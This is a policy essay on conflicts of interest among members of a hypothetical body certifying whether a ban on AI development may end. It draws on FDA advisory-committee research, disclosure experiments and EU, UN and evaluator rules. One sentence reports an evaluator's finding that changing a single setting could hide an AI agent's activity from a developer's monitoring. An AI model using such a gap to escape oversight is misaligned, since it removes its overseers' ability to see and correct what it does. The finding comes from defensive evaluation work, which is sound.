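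The type of tie mattered too. According to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote in its favour, provided they had no ties to competitors. Members who took fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than untied members to support the sponsor. The fund does not list advisory-board membership among the common ties, so the figure of 4.97 may be based on few people. The difference between members tied only to the sponsor and those also tied to competitors is more reliable, and it could explain why the earlier studies found no link between sponsor ties and votes.

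Other researchers have not settled the matter. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts. When they used a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did.

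Cooper and Golec also found that after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval went up. If the new rules caused both changes, excluding experts with conflicts of interest had the opposite effect to the one Congress wanted. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the drugs that companies submitted. Still, the result is some reason to doubt that recusal makes a panel more cautious, because less expert members may be easier to persuade.

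### A worked example with thirteen members

Pham-Kanter's estimates describe single votes, and modest shifts in several members' votes can add up. Suppose a certifying body has 13 members, four of whom have ties only to companies that want development to resume. The evidence is finely balanced, so each of the nine untied members has a 50% chance of voting yes, or odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 then gives each tied member a 60% chance (1.49/2.49). AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports a talk in which Pham-Kanter gave a matching gap of about ten percentage points. With the advisory-board ratio of 4.97, the chance would be 83%.

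Let X be the number of yes votes among the nine untied members and Y the number among the four tied ones. If members vote independently, the chance of at least seven yes votes is:

P(approval) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(X ≥ 7 − y), for y from 0 to 4

For example, all four tied members vote yes 13% of the time. Approval then needs only three of the other nine votes, which happens 91% of the time. If none of the four votes yes, approval needs seven of the nine, which happens 9% of the time. Adding up the five cases gives a 59% chance of approval. The same method gives the rest of the table. A two-thirds rule requires nine votes of 13, or six of nine if the four tied members are recused.

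| What happens to the four tied members | Approval by simple majority | Approval by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| They vote, with a 60% chance of yes each | 59% | 19% |
| They vote, with an 83% chance of yes each | 79% | 35% |
| They are absent, and the rule counts votes cast | 50% | 25% |
| They are absent, and the rule counts all 13 seats | 9% | 0.2% |
| Untied substitutes replace them | 50% | 13% |

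Under a simple majority, ordinary ties raise the chance of approval by nine percentage points and the strongest ties raise it by 29. A two-thirds rule makes approval much less likely, but under that rule the strongest ties still more than double the chance of approval compared with a panel of 13 untied members.

Recusal can have perverse results. If a two-thirds rule counts only votes cast, recusing the four members with ordinary ties raises the chance of approval from 19% to 25%, because a small group's vote is more likely to fall far from an even split than a large group's. If the rule counts all seats, the empty ones count against approval, as on the earlier panel of nine, and all nine remaining members would have to agree to reach two-thirds. People who wanted the ban to continue could then make approval less likely just by challenging members' impartiality. Substitutes avoid both problems,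 so a founding law should provide for them and state which members the threshold counts.

The example exaggerates how often ties would matter in practice. If each of the nine untied members had an 80% chance of voting yes, they would approve by simple majority 98% of the time, and letting the tied members vote would raise that only to a little over 99%. Real members' votes also cluster, because members hear the same evidence and listen to one another. Of the 76 votes Lurie and colleagues studied, 34 were unanimous. Four exclusive ties on one panel would also be unusual for the FDA. Ackerley and colleagues found a tie of any kind in 21% of members' appearances there, and most of these ties were to competitors. Four would be less surprising on an AI panel, since so many of the specialists have worked for a few companies.

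### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The usual argument for disclosure is that people who know about an adviser's interest can take it into account. Three researchers tested that idea with jars of coins.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate how much money a jar held and paid them for accuracy. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had a closer look at the jar. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed high, and the researchers told some of the volunteers about this incentive. Advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed. Volunteers who knew about it discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. For example, if disclosure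 leads an adviser to add another $4 to a suggestion and the listener to subtract only $2, the listener does worse than without disclosure.

The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice have a strategic reason to overstate it, and they may also feel morally licensed to do so because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments that supported both explanations. Listeners also discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A panel that includes members with and without conflicts of interest gives the public some chance to make that comparison, provided each member publishes separate reasons.

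*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by the psychologist Sunita Sah with George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, also found that people who learned of an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing meant denying the adviser a benefit that both of them knew about. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the interest, and when people could decide in private. The FDA already has an official read out members' conflicts at the start of a meeting. A certifying body could do the same and have members record a first vote in private before they discuss the case.

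Disclosure worked better when advisers could still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to decline. A certifying body should therefore tell candidates exactly what it will publish before they accept a seat, so that they still have time to sell shares or end a contract.

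In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) changed the coin-jar game so that advisers had reputations and competed for clients. They conclude that disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete. A member of a certifying body would not face that pressure, because they would have no clients to lose and might cast only one important vote.

Some laboratory studies find that disclosure protects people, and real life adds feedback, penalties and professional norms that the simplest games leave out. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A scientist who has spent years on a company's safety methods may sincerely believe in them,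 and colleagues can learn little from a disclosure form about how far to discount that belief.

### Telling an ethics office or telling the public

The coin-jar experiments tested disclosure to the person receiving the advice. When a member discloses a tie to an ethics office instead, the office does not have to guess how much the tie has distorted the member's judgment, because it can tell the member to sell the shares or keep the member out of the vote. A member whom the office has cleared might still feel free to be less careful, but the coin-jar results cannot show how often that happens.

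Public disclosure relies on others to discount the votes of members with conflicts of interest. FDA officials can do this because their advisers' votes are not binding. On a certifying body that makes the final decision, a conflicted member's vote would count in full even if many people distrusted it. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for recusal on such a body.

Publication might still discourage people from acquiring ties, but the evidence is mixed. Lurie and colleagues found that after the FDA issued disclosure guidance in 2002, it disclosed the type of tie, its value and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor at least 94% of the time at product meetings. But the guidance had little effect on how many members had ties or how many the FDA recused. The share of conflicts for which the FDA named the competitor also fell from 54% to 1%, because the guidance did not require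 competitors' names.

Laws that publish drug companies' payments to doctors have had uneven effects too. In the research that Deck and Tracy review, a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. The 2012 federal law barely changed the average payment, and companies ended up paying larger sums to fewer doctors. A study of state laws found that payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. If AI experts reacted the same way, publication would deter people with trivial ties but do little about those with large ones.

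The strongest reason to publish disclosures is that it lets outsiders check the ethics office. The FDA refused to give Lurie and colleagues members' financial forms, so they worked from meeting transcripts. They could not have done the study without public statements. Even the forms would not be enough to judge the FDA's decisions. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls for more openness about the policies the FDA uses to decide what counts as a conflict.

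Both kinds of disclosure miss ties that the form doesn't ask about. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied members who were active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. The FDA has paid less attention to this kind of tie. The AI equivalent would be a member who takes no money from a developer but helps to run a charity that does.

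### From drug votes to an exit decision

Financial ties are not assigned at random. A company may hire an expert because that person already likes its drug, and investors buy shares in companies whose products they think will succeed. Such members might have voted yes without the money. Public speakers at FDA meetings show how strong this selection can be. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that ties affect members' votes, but speakers with ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying favourably. Sponsors can choose which patients and doctors to bring, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases of a sponsor flying a speaker in.

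Making members of an AI body sell their shares might not change their votes. An engineer who joined a company because its safety methods seemed sound would probably still think so after selling. Recusal would keep any bias the engineer had out of the vote, but it would also exclude an honest technical opinion.

The FDA's screening also makes the estimates hard to apply to an AI certification body. Researchers could study only the ties that the agency had allowed, and most were small. In Ackerley and colleagues' data, 83% of consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less. Someone who left a leading AI company with shares could have millions at stake. The studies do not establish how bias grows with the size of a tie, so it would be rash to assume that the modest average effects they found apply to stakes that large.

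Pham-Kanter's reassuring result for committee members with several industry ties may not apply to AI. If those members were impartial because their interests in rival drug makers offset each other, that balance would disappear in an exit decision, where most developers would gain from the same answer. Fees from five AI companies would then be worse than fees from one. But the members may instead have been impartial because experts whom many companies want to hire don't depend on any one of them, in which case the result might hold for AI too. The vote records don't show which explanation is right, so a cautious founding law would not treat a spread of industry ties as a safeguard.

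The wording of a question may also affect how advisers vote, according to Daval and colleagues in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, who note that the FDA has worded the same regulatory question in many ways. A panel asked whether AI development "can proceed safely" might vote differently from one asked whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the founding law fixed the wording, nobody could adjust it to suit whichever members were eligible.

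The hardest problem is that a difference in votes does not show who was right. Tied members may vote yes more often because they are biased, or because they understand the product better. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to judge votes against the FDA's final decisions and against share prices. For drugs the FDA later approved, tied members were about 40% less likely than untied members to have voted no. But FDA officials know how the committee voted before they decide, so their decision is not an independent test of who was right. Share prices reflect what investors expect regulators to do as well as how good the drug is.

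A decision to let AI development resume would be no easier to check for accuracy, but some of the judgments behind it would be. Before each major safety test, members could privately predict whether the system would pass, and the body could score their predictions after the test. After a few dozen tests, it could compare the accuracy of members with and without conflicts of interest, and see whether the conflicted members' errors tended to favor their interests.

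## Which financial ties should exclude an AI expert?

Most of the ties in the FDA studies were small, but AI experts often have large ones. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Others depend on those companies for research money, free computing or a partner's income. An exit decision could change the value of all these ties, though by very different amounts, so a founding law's drafters would have to decide which ones should disqualify an expert.

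### How a vote could change the value of each tie

AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's to keep) over several years. Vested shares are the simplest case. A vote to resume would probably raise the share price of a company that was waiting to train a new general model. It could lower the share price of the company selling the best existing model, because that company would no longer be protected from new rivals. The certifying body should not ignore a member's shares because it is unsure which effect to expect, since the member may have a good idea.

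Employees normally lose unvested shares when their employment ends. An engineer on leave from a developer to serve on the certifying body would therefore have both the shares and the job to lose.

Options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, magnify the effect of any change in the share price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a member has options to buy 10,000 of them at $90. Using the options now would yield $100,000. If a vote to resume lifted the price to $120, they would yield $300,000, a gain of $200,000. Someone with $100,000 of ordinary shares would gain only $20,000. A rule that counted only shares already issued would miss the larger stake. MIT's *Policy and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2017) includes options and other "contingent ownership interests" in its definition of equity.

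Holdings through funds are usually much weaker ties. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor with no AI shares may still own units of an index fund, or shares in a company that has invested in an AI developer. A member might have $200,000 in a technology fund that keeps 10% of its money in one software company. If a stake in a private AI developer makes up 5% of the software company's value and the developer doubles in value, the member gains about $1,000. The gain would be much larger if a vote to resume raised the share prices of many of the fund's companies at once, as in the earlier example of a broad share fund.

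Research grants seldom make a professor rich, but a laboratory may need them to pay its staff. A developer might fund more outside research if it could train new systems again, and might cut its grants if the ban had ended its main business. Computing credits are easier to overlook because no money changes hands. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. An evaluator or university laboratory that lost such access would have to pay for it or stop the work.

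The future work a consulting contract might lead to can matter more than what the contract pays now. Developers preparing for certification would want advice from people who understand the tests, so a vote to resume could bring a consultant years of work.

A partner who works at a developer earns a salary and often receives shares. Rules differ on whose interests count. The main US conflict statute covers a spouse and minor children, while the EU's form for its AI panel covers spouses, registered partners, children and parents. Neither lists a partner who is unmarried and unregistered. The FDA's appearance test would cover such a partner if they lived with the member, and the EU form's final question covers anything else that could cast doubt on the applicant's independence.

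Experts who favour the ban can have financial ties too. If the ban ended and a safety organisation could no longer raise money, a researcher it employed might lose income. Non-profits issue no shares, so a rule about equity would not cover this tie.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. Each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Someone who made that pledge with $5 billion of shares would still keep $1 billion. If any of the donated money went to safety organisations, their staff would also have an interest in Anthropic's share price. METR prevents that kind of tie by banning donations from AI company employees.

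Employees who own tiny fractions of such a company can have very large stakes. At a hypothetical developer worth $500 billion, an engineer who owns 0.01% has $50 million in shares. That is 2,000 times the $25,000 that an FDA adviser may hold in one company when a decision affects a whole industry.

Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private AI companies struggle to sell their shares at short notice. A private company's shares have few buyers, and the company often has to approve the sale. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, employees can sell their shares there, usually after waiting some months. A certifying body could then reasonably tell candidates to sell before they join.

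The FDA exempts small holdings only in publicly traded companies, so an adviser with $20,000 of shares in a private AI developer would need a waiver, but would no longer need one if the developer went public. Index funds would then start to buy the shares, and many candidates who have never worked in AI would hold small stakes through those funds.

### Rules for today's AI panels and evaluators

The European Union has the most detailed rules for an AI panel. Its scientific panel advises the European Commission's AI Office on enforcing the EU's AI Act and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for, or having a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term. The bar covers providers of any AI system, however specialised, but does not mention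 shares.

A literal reading of "contractual relationship" could include a paid subscription to a chatbot. The regulation seems to avoid this problem by referring to relationships that could affect a member's independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits that qualification. A literal reading might also exclude former employees with unexercised stock options, since an option is a contract with the company.

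Applicants must declare the past five years' jobs, unpaid posts, consulting, board seats and research support. Support counts even if it was non-monetary, such as free computing, or went to the applicant's institution. Applicants also list patents, relevant family interests, and any current investment that exceeds €10,000 in one company or carries at least 5% of its votes. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials decide whether it is a conflict, and if it is, they can reject the applicant or exclude them from particular discussions, drafting work or votes. The European Commission publishes members' declarations but asks search engines not to show them.

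The United Nations established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members summarise research and must disclose conflicts of interest, but the founding resolution left much of the detail open. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel's own leaders have to write its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, member states set these rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Four of the AI panel's 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. The EU rules would bar all four if their employers provide AI systems, as the largest of these companies do.

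Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (July 2026) that the panel's report did not establish the panel's independence. The report named the panel's donors without giving amounts or conditions, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. The critics said these omissions were not evidence of capture, but they asked the panel to publish each member's interests and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. They compared the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of members' declarations, and with the UN climate panel, where a committee reviews confidential declarations. The article disclosed that one author had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the publisher had received grants from one of the panel's donors.

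Outside evaluators have a stricter rule on shares. Kalkar and colleagues report that AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires people to stand aside if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company under evaluation. They mention no minimum amount. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover funds, grants or consulting fees. AEF-1 deals with financial dependence through disclosure instead of recusal. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a broader policy at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Apollo recuses staff who have any financial interest in the company they would evaluate.

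Britain publishes the outside interests of Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs its AI Security Institute. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, names the AI investments that officials considered a conflict and explains what happened to them. It also mentions investments that officials judged irrelevant to the institute's work but does not name them all, so outsiders cannot check that judgment.

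### Three candidates under three sets of rules

Suppose three people apply to join a panel that will advise on whether AI development may resume. Officials treat the question as a particular matter affecting a whole industry and apply AEF-1 as if the panel were evaluating every AI developer.

- Osei left a private AI developer two years ago and still owns $3 million of its shares.
- Varga owns no shares but earns €4,000 a year advising a small company that sells AI software for reading X-rays.
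- Moreau is a professor whose university laboratory receives a grant and free computing from a developer. Moreau's spouse owns $20,000 of shares in a different developer, which is listed on a stock exchange.

| Candidate | FDA | EU | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | Excluded, with rare exceptions | Officials decide | Excluded |
| Varga | Probably accepted | Excluded | Accepted after disclosure |
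| Moreau | Probably accepted | Officials decide | Excluded |

The FDA's rules do not exempt Osei's shares, because the company is private, and the shares are worth 60 times the agency's $50,000 ceiling for waivers. AEF-1 excludes Osei for holding any shares. The EU's bar does not apply, because Osei no longer works for the developer and has no contract with it. Osei would still have to declare the shares, and officials would probably see a conflict, but they could appoint Osei with restrictions.

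Varga has the smallest stake of the three but is the only one the EU rules exclude automatically. The X-ray company provides an AI system, so any contract with it disqualifies Varga, at least as the call is worded. FDA staff would ask whether a vote to resume would have a direct and predictable effect on Varga's fees. General AI might one day replace the X-ray software, but that is probably too speculative to count. If staff disagreed, Varga could seek a waiver, since €4,000 is far below the ceiling.

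Moreau's result under the FDA's rules depends on the panel being advisory. The spouse's shares are below the $25,000 limit, and the exemption for advisers' employers would probably cover the university's grant. If the panel's vote were binding, that exemption would not apply and Moreau might need a waiver.

AEF-1 would exclude Moreau because of the spouse's shares. If the spouse sold them, Moreau could take part after disclosing the laboratory's grant and computing credits, even though Moreau's research may depend on them. In the EU, officials would weigh all of these ties. The bar on employment and contracts probably would not apply, because the university signed the grant agreement, but it might apply if Moreau had personally accepted the terms for the computing credits.

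None of these rules automatically excludes a salaried employee of a safety organisation. The EU form requires applicants to declare posts at non-profits with an interest in the panel's work, but the outright bar covers only AI providers. A certifying body that copied the EU approach would exclude company employees but let officials decide whether to admit employees of safety organisations. That could produce the bias towards delay in the example of the nine-member panel. A more even-handed rule would bar anyone with a current salary or paid contract from an organisation that develops general AI or campaigns for or against the ban. It could exempt companies like Varga's, whose business the vote would hardly affect.

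### Can anyone manage a conflict?

The AI Act requires the EU panel's experts to be impartial and calls for active management of potential conflicts of interest. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, thinks such management is impossible. In a September 2024 letter to the Commission about the choice of panel members, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, ICCL quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

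The ICCL gives two main reasons. First, AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks, so an official who tries to manage each tie may not recognise how far the companies' influence extends. Second, courts may overturn decisions if the panel does not appear impartial. The letter cites a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company won a challenge on those grounds. A certifying body would face the same risk, because the losing side would have a strong reason to sue. If a court struck down an exit decision over one member's shares, the process might have to start again.

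Supporters of managing conflicts reply that total exclusion would shut out too much expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, calls it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone who has ever been connected with a leading developer, and favours proportionate disclosure and management instead. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from owning shares in the audited company, but let others on the team keep theirs if they disclose them. Some of the authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which would find it harder to recruit under a stricter rule. This gives those authors an interest in the answer, but is no reason to dismiss their argument.

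The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. A lifetime ban on anyone who once worked at an AI company would exclude many people with useful knowledge. A ban on current shares, salaries and contracts would exclude fewer, because some people could comply by selling their shares or ending a contract. The argument that experts are scarce is therefore much stronger against the lifetime ban.

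### How many experts would be left?

The ICCL's letter says the Commission would have no difficulty finding excellent, impartial members, because the Commission and EU governments already fund the best academics. But the letter also quotes a US antitrust official who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming "increasingly rare" in many fields. *Embedded Assessments* says the pool of experts is small but, like the ICCL, doesn't estimate its size. It also doesn't estimate what share of experts have disqualifying ties.

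If four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company, the panel offers a little evidence that a body can recruit dozens of respected experts without relying heavily on those companies' employees. But the other 36 may have shares, grants or consulting contracts, and without published declarations outsiders cannot tell how many would pass a stricter test. The panel also summarises research across all of AI, whereas a certifying body would need people who can judge whether particular safety methods work.

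The FDA's experience suggests that excluding experts with financial ties does reduce expertise to some extent. Its consultants found that committee members with conflict-of-interest waivers were better qualified, and Cooper and Golec found that average expertise fell after Congress tightened the rules in 2007. Neither finding measures vacancies, but vacancy figures would not settle the question either, because a seat can stay empty when officials are slow to make appointments, and a committee can fill every seat with people who know less.

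A certifying body would also need far fewer people than the auditing industry that Brundage and colleagues want to build. A panel of 13 with 13 substitutes needs 26. The shortage would be most serious in narrow specialities. Suppose the body needs at least one expert in each of six specialities, and only ten people in the world are qualified in each. If each person independently has an 80% chance of a disqualifying tie, about 12 of the 60 will be eligible on average. The chance that at least one speciality has nobody left is:

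1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁶ ≈ 49%

If the chance of a disqualifying tie falls to 60%, perhaps because people can sell their shares, the chance of a gap drops to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why drafters should find out how many experts could remove their ties before concluding that the body needs waivers.

Which ties should exclude an expert also depends on whether members need to have worked inside a company to understand its safety methods. *Embedded Assessments* describes a pilot in which one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic. METR found that changing a single setting could hide an AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring. It said some of the weaknesses it found would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The pilot suggests that good access can give outsiders much of the knowledge that insiders have, though it does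 not show that outsiders could judge every safety method equally well.

### Selling shares

The remedies between outright exclusion and a waiver try to remove the financial stake or to separate a person's knowledge from their vote. Selling the shares is the most direct. When Hogarth took up the British post in June 2023, he had investments in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he sold his shares in the first three at their value on the day he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He kept his stake in Stability AI under an arrangement that gives him no personal gain from it.

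Fixing the price of members' shares on the day of appointment would suit a certifying body, because a private sale might take months and members' early work could affect the price. But someone would have to agree to buy at that price, which could be difficult if the shares had since fallen. The arrangement for Stability AI would help with shares that nobody will buy. For example, a member could sign over any future gain to the public treasury. A general promise to give money away later would be weaker, since the member could change their mind or gain influence by choosing who receives it.

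Requiring members to sell their shares could also affect who applies. Suppose a candidate's shares are worth $1 million during the ban and would be worth $3 million after a vote to resume or $500,000 after a refusal. A candidate who thinks resumption has a 50% chance expects the shares to be worth $1.75 million, so selling them now means an expected loss of $750,000. One who thinks it has a 10% chance expects them to be worth $750,000 and would gain by selling. The break-even point is 20%, so the rule would discourage shareholders who think resumption is likelier than that, and they are probably more likely than others to think it safe. Higher pay could offset some of the loss, but it would have to be very large for the biggest shareholders.

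### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what the trust buys or sells. But a member who puts $3 million of AI shares into a trust still knows that a vote to resume might make them richer. The trust removes the conflict only after the trustee has sold those shares and the member can no longer guess what the trust owns.

A blind trust would not solve Osei's problem, because a trustee could not easily sell private shares either. Because an exit decision would affect so many companies, a trustee who sold shares in one developer might also buy shares in another, or in a chip maker. The founding law could require the trustee to sell all AI-related holdings by a fixed date and buy no more until after the vote. But an expert who sold the holdings directly and bought government bonds would achieve much the same result, and outsiders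 could check it more easily.

### Alternates

Alternates can take a recused member's place so that the body still has a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid vote. The EU panel has a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat. If the European Commission dismisses a member, it can appoint someone from the list for the rest of the term. Those on the list must update their declarations of interest before they join the panel and whenever their circumstances change.

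A certifying body would need alternates who were better prepared than that. A decision on whether development may resume might follow months of hearings, and a person who arrived on the last day could not judge the evidence. Alternates could attend every hearing without voting, as substitute jurors do in long trials. The law should fix the order in which they step in, or have officials draw lots. Otherwise whoever chose the replacement could pick someone likely to vote their way. Each speciality would need its own alternate, or an economist could replace the body's only expert on containing AI systems.

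### Experts who testify but do not vote

If the Commission cannot find enough experts without conflicts of interest, the ICCL suggests considering those with conflicts for the AI Act's separate advisory forum rather than the scientific panel. The scientific panel can hold a hearing with outside groups if at least three members ask for one, and it must publish the participants and conclusions. A certifying body could use similar hearings to question company engineers about their safety methods without giving them a vote.

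Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which someone who recently left an AI company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under an audit leader with no direct stake. They acknowledge that the leader might become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Requiring leaders to sign their findings could help, and there is evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve audits. Each member of a certifying body could sign a written explanation of their vote, which would make it harder for them to repeat an engineer's opinion without understanding it.

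An expert who loses their vote still has influence. In the coin-jar experiments, listeners discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the bias. If Osei were the only witness who understood a company's method for containing AI systems, the panel might follow Osei's advice as closely as if Osei had a vote. The body would need a second expert, with no ties to that company, to repeat the important tests and question Osei in public. Osei should then leave before the members deliberate.

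## Is a known opinion about AI risk a conflict of interest?

Candidates for the certifying body can remove a financial conflict by selling shares before they take a seat, but they can't remove an opinion that way. Many of the people best qualified to judge AI safety have taken sides in public. Some signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, some have worked for safety organisations, and others have argued that AI development should go faster. An opinion alone is a poor reason to exclude any of them. Being paid to promote one side, or refusing to consider evidence for the other, is a much better reason.

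### The debate in medicine

Panels that write medical guidelines have the same problem, because the specialists who know a treatment best have often built their careers on it. In *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (2010), Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described new rules that gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones. The rules were for an American College of Chest Physicians panel that was revising its advice on preventing blood clots. They defined an intellectual conflict as academic work that could attach someone to a point of view and so distort their judgment about a specific recommendation. The main examples were writing an original study or holding a research grant directly related to the recommendation.

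The college kept these specialists on the panel but limited their role. A methodologist without important conflicts took charge of each chapter. Specialists with conflicts could help gather and interpret the evidence, but they were supposed to stay out of decisions about which treatment to recommend and how strongly.

The argument for such rules is that reputation can bias people as money does. A researcher whose best-known paper supports a drug loses standing if the panel rejects the drug. Some evidence for this comes from breast cancer screening. In 2012, Susan Norris and colleagues found that guidelines with radiologists among their authors were more likely to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. But radiologists also earn money from mammograms, so the finding can't separate the effect of belief from that of income.

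Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy replied to this view in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). Everyone has beliefs, training and experience that shape their judgment, so a rule that counts these as conflicts leaves nobody without one. Bero and Grundy worry that such a rule makes it harder to deal clearly with financial interests, which substantial evidence links to bias in research. If every member of a panel has a conflict, a company's paid consultant looks no worse than a colleague with a favourite theory. They would still manage nonfinancial interests, but separately and by other means.

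Guyatt and colleagues were mostly concerned with people judging their own research, while Bero and Grundy were defending the right to hold views at all, so a certifying body could accept both points. If the body had to decide whether a method of containing AI systems works, the method's inventor would have an intellectual conflict under the chest physicians' rules, whatever the inventor thought of the ban. Someone who had only signed a petition would probably have none, because a signature is not research on the question.

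Bero and Grundy's warning about dilution also applies to staff time, because an ethics office that has to review every candidate's essays, interviews and posts has less time to trace their shareholdings. The chest physicians' rules were also hard to enforce. Ignacio Neumann and colleagues reported in 2013 that compliance was low when the panel voted anonymously.

### Bias, closed minds and balance

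The US National Academies adopted a policy in 2003 that distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias. A conflict is an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. The Academies exclude people with a relevant conflict unless it is unavoidable and publicly disclosed. A bias comes from views a person has stated or from close identification with a group. It does not normally disqualify anyone, and the policy recommends balancing members with different biases against each other.

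The policy has two exceptions. A bias rules a person out if it is so strong that they are unwilling, or reasonably appear unwilling, to consider contrary evidence. A fixed public position can also become a conflict when a duty or interest comes with it, for example if the person is currently president of a society that holds the same position.

American courts have set a more permissive test for officials who make rules. In the late 1970s Michael Pertschuk, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, criticised television advertising aimed at children while the commission was considering restrictions on it. Advertisers sued to remove him from the proceeding and won in the lower court. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), the appeals court reversed that decision, holding that a court should disqualify a commissioner from rulemaking only on clear and convincing evidence of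 an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Doubts about Pertschuk's impartiality persisted after the ruling, and he withdrew anyway.

A little arithmetic shows how much this test allows. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that members should vote to resume only if the chance that development is unsafe is below 1 in 100. If a member starts with a probability *p* that it is unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence the member needs. The evidence must be more than *K* times as likely to appear if development is safe as if it is unsafe, where:

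K = 99 × p / (1 − p)

A member who starts at 10% needs evidence with a ratio of 11, one who starts at 50% needs 99, and one who starts at 90% needs 891. Only a member who starts at 100% has an unalterably closed mind in the strict sense, because no evidence could change it. Under the court's test, a member who starts at 90% could therefore serve, despite needing evidence 81 times as strong as a member who starts at 10%. That may be acceptable if the member has good reasons for starting at 90%, but the test does not cover those reasons.

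The test also depends on what kind of decision the body is making. When an agency decides a case about a particular company, courts apply a stricter standard and disqualify an official if a disinterested observer might conclude that the official had partly prejudged the case. An exit decision that lifted the ban for everyone would look more like a rule, while one that approved a single company's application would look more like a case, and a member who had praised or condemned that company's safety work might have to withdraw. The founding law should state which standard applies, or the losing side will ask a court to decide after the vote.

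The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates the mix of views on a committee instead of the views of each member. It requires the membership of US advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The act doesn't define balance, and judges disagree about whether they can enforce it. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the requirement in a case about trade advisers because it found no usable standard in the law. But in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The act covers only committees that give advice, so a certifying body with a binding vote would need its own balance clause.

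Three invented candidates show how the tests differ:

- Ito is a computer scientist who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* and has no other tie to either side.
- Rahman is a professor who writes newspaper columns calling the ban a costly mistake, and has no money in AI.
- Novak earns a salary from a group that campaigns to keep the ban.

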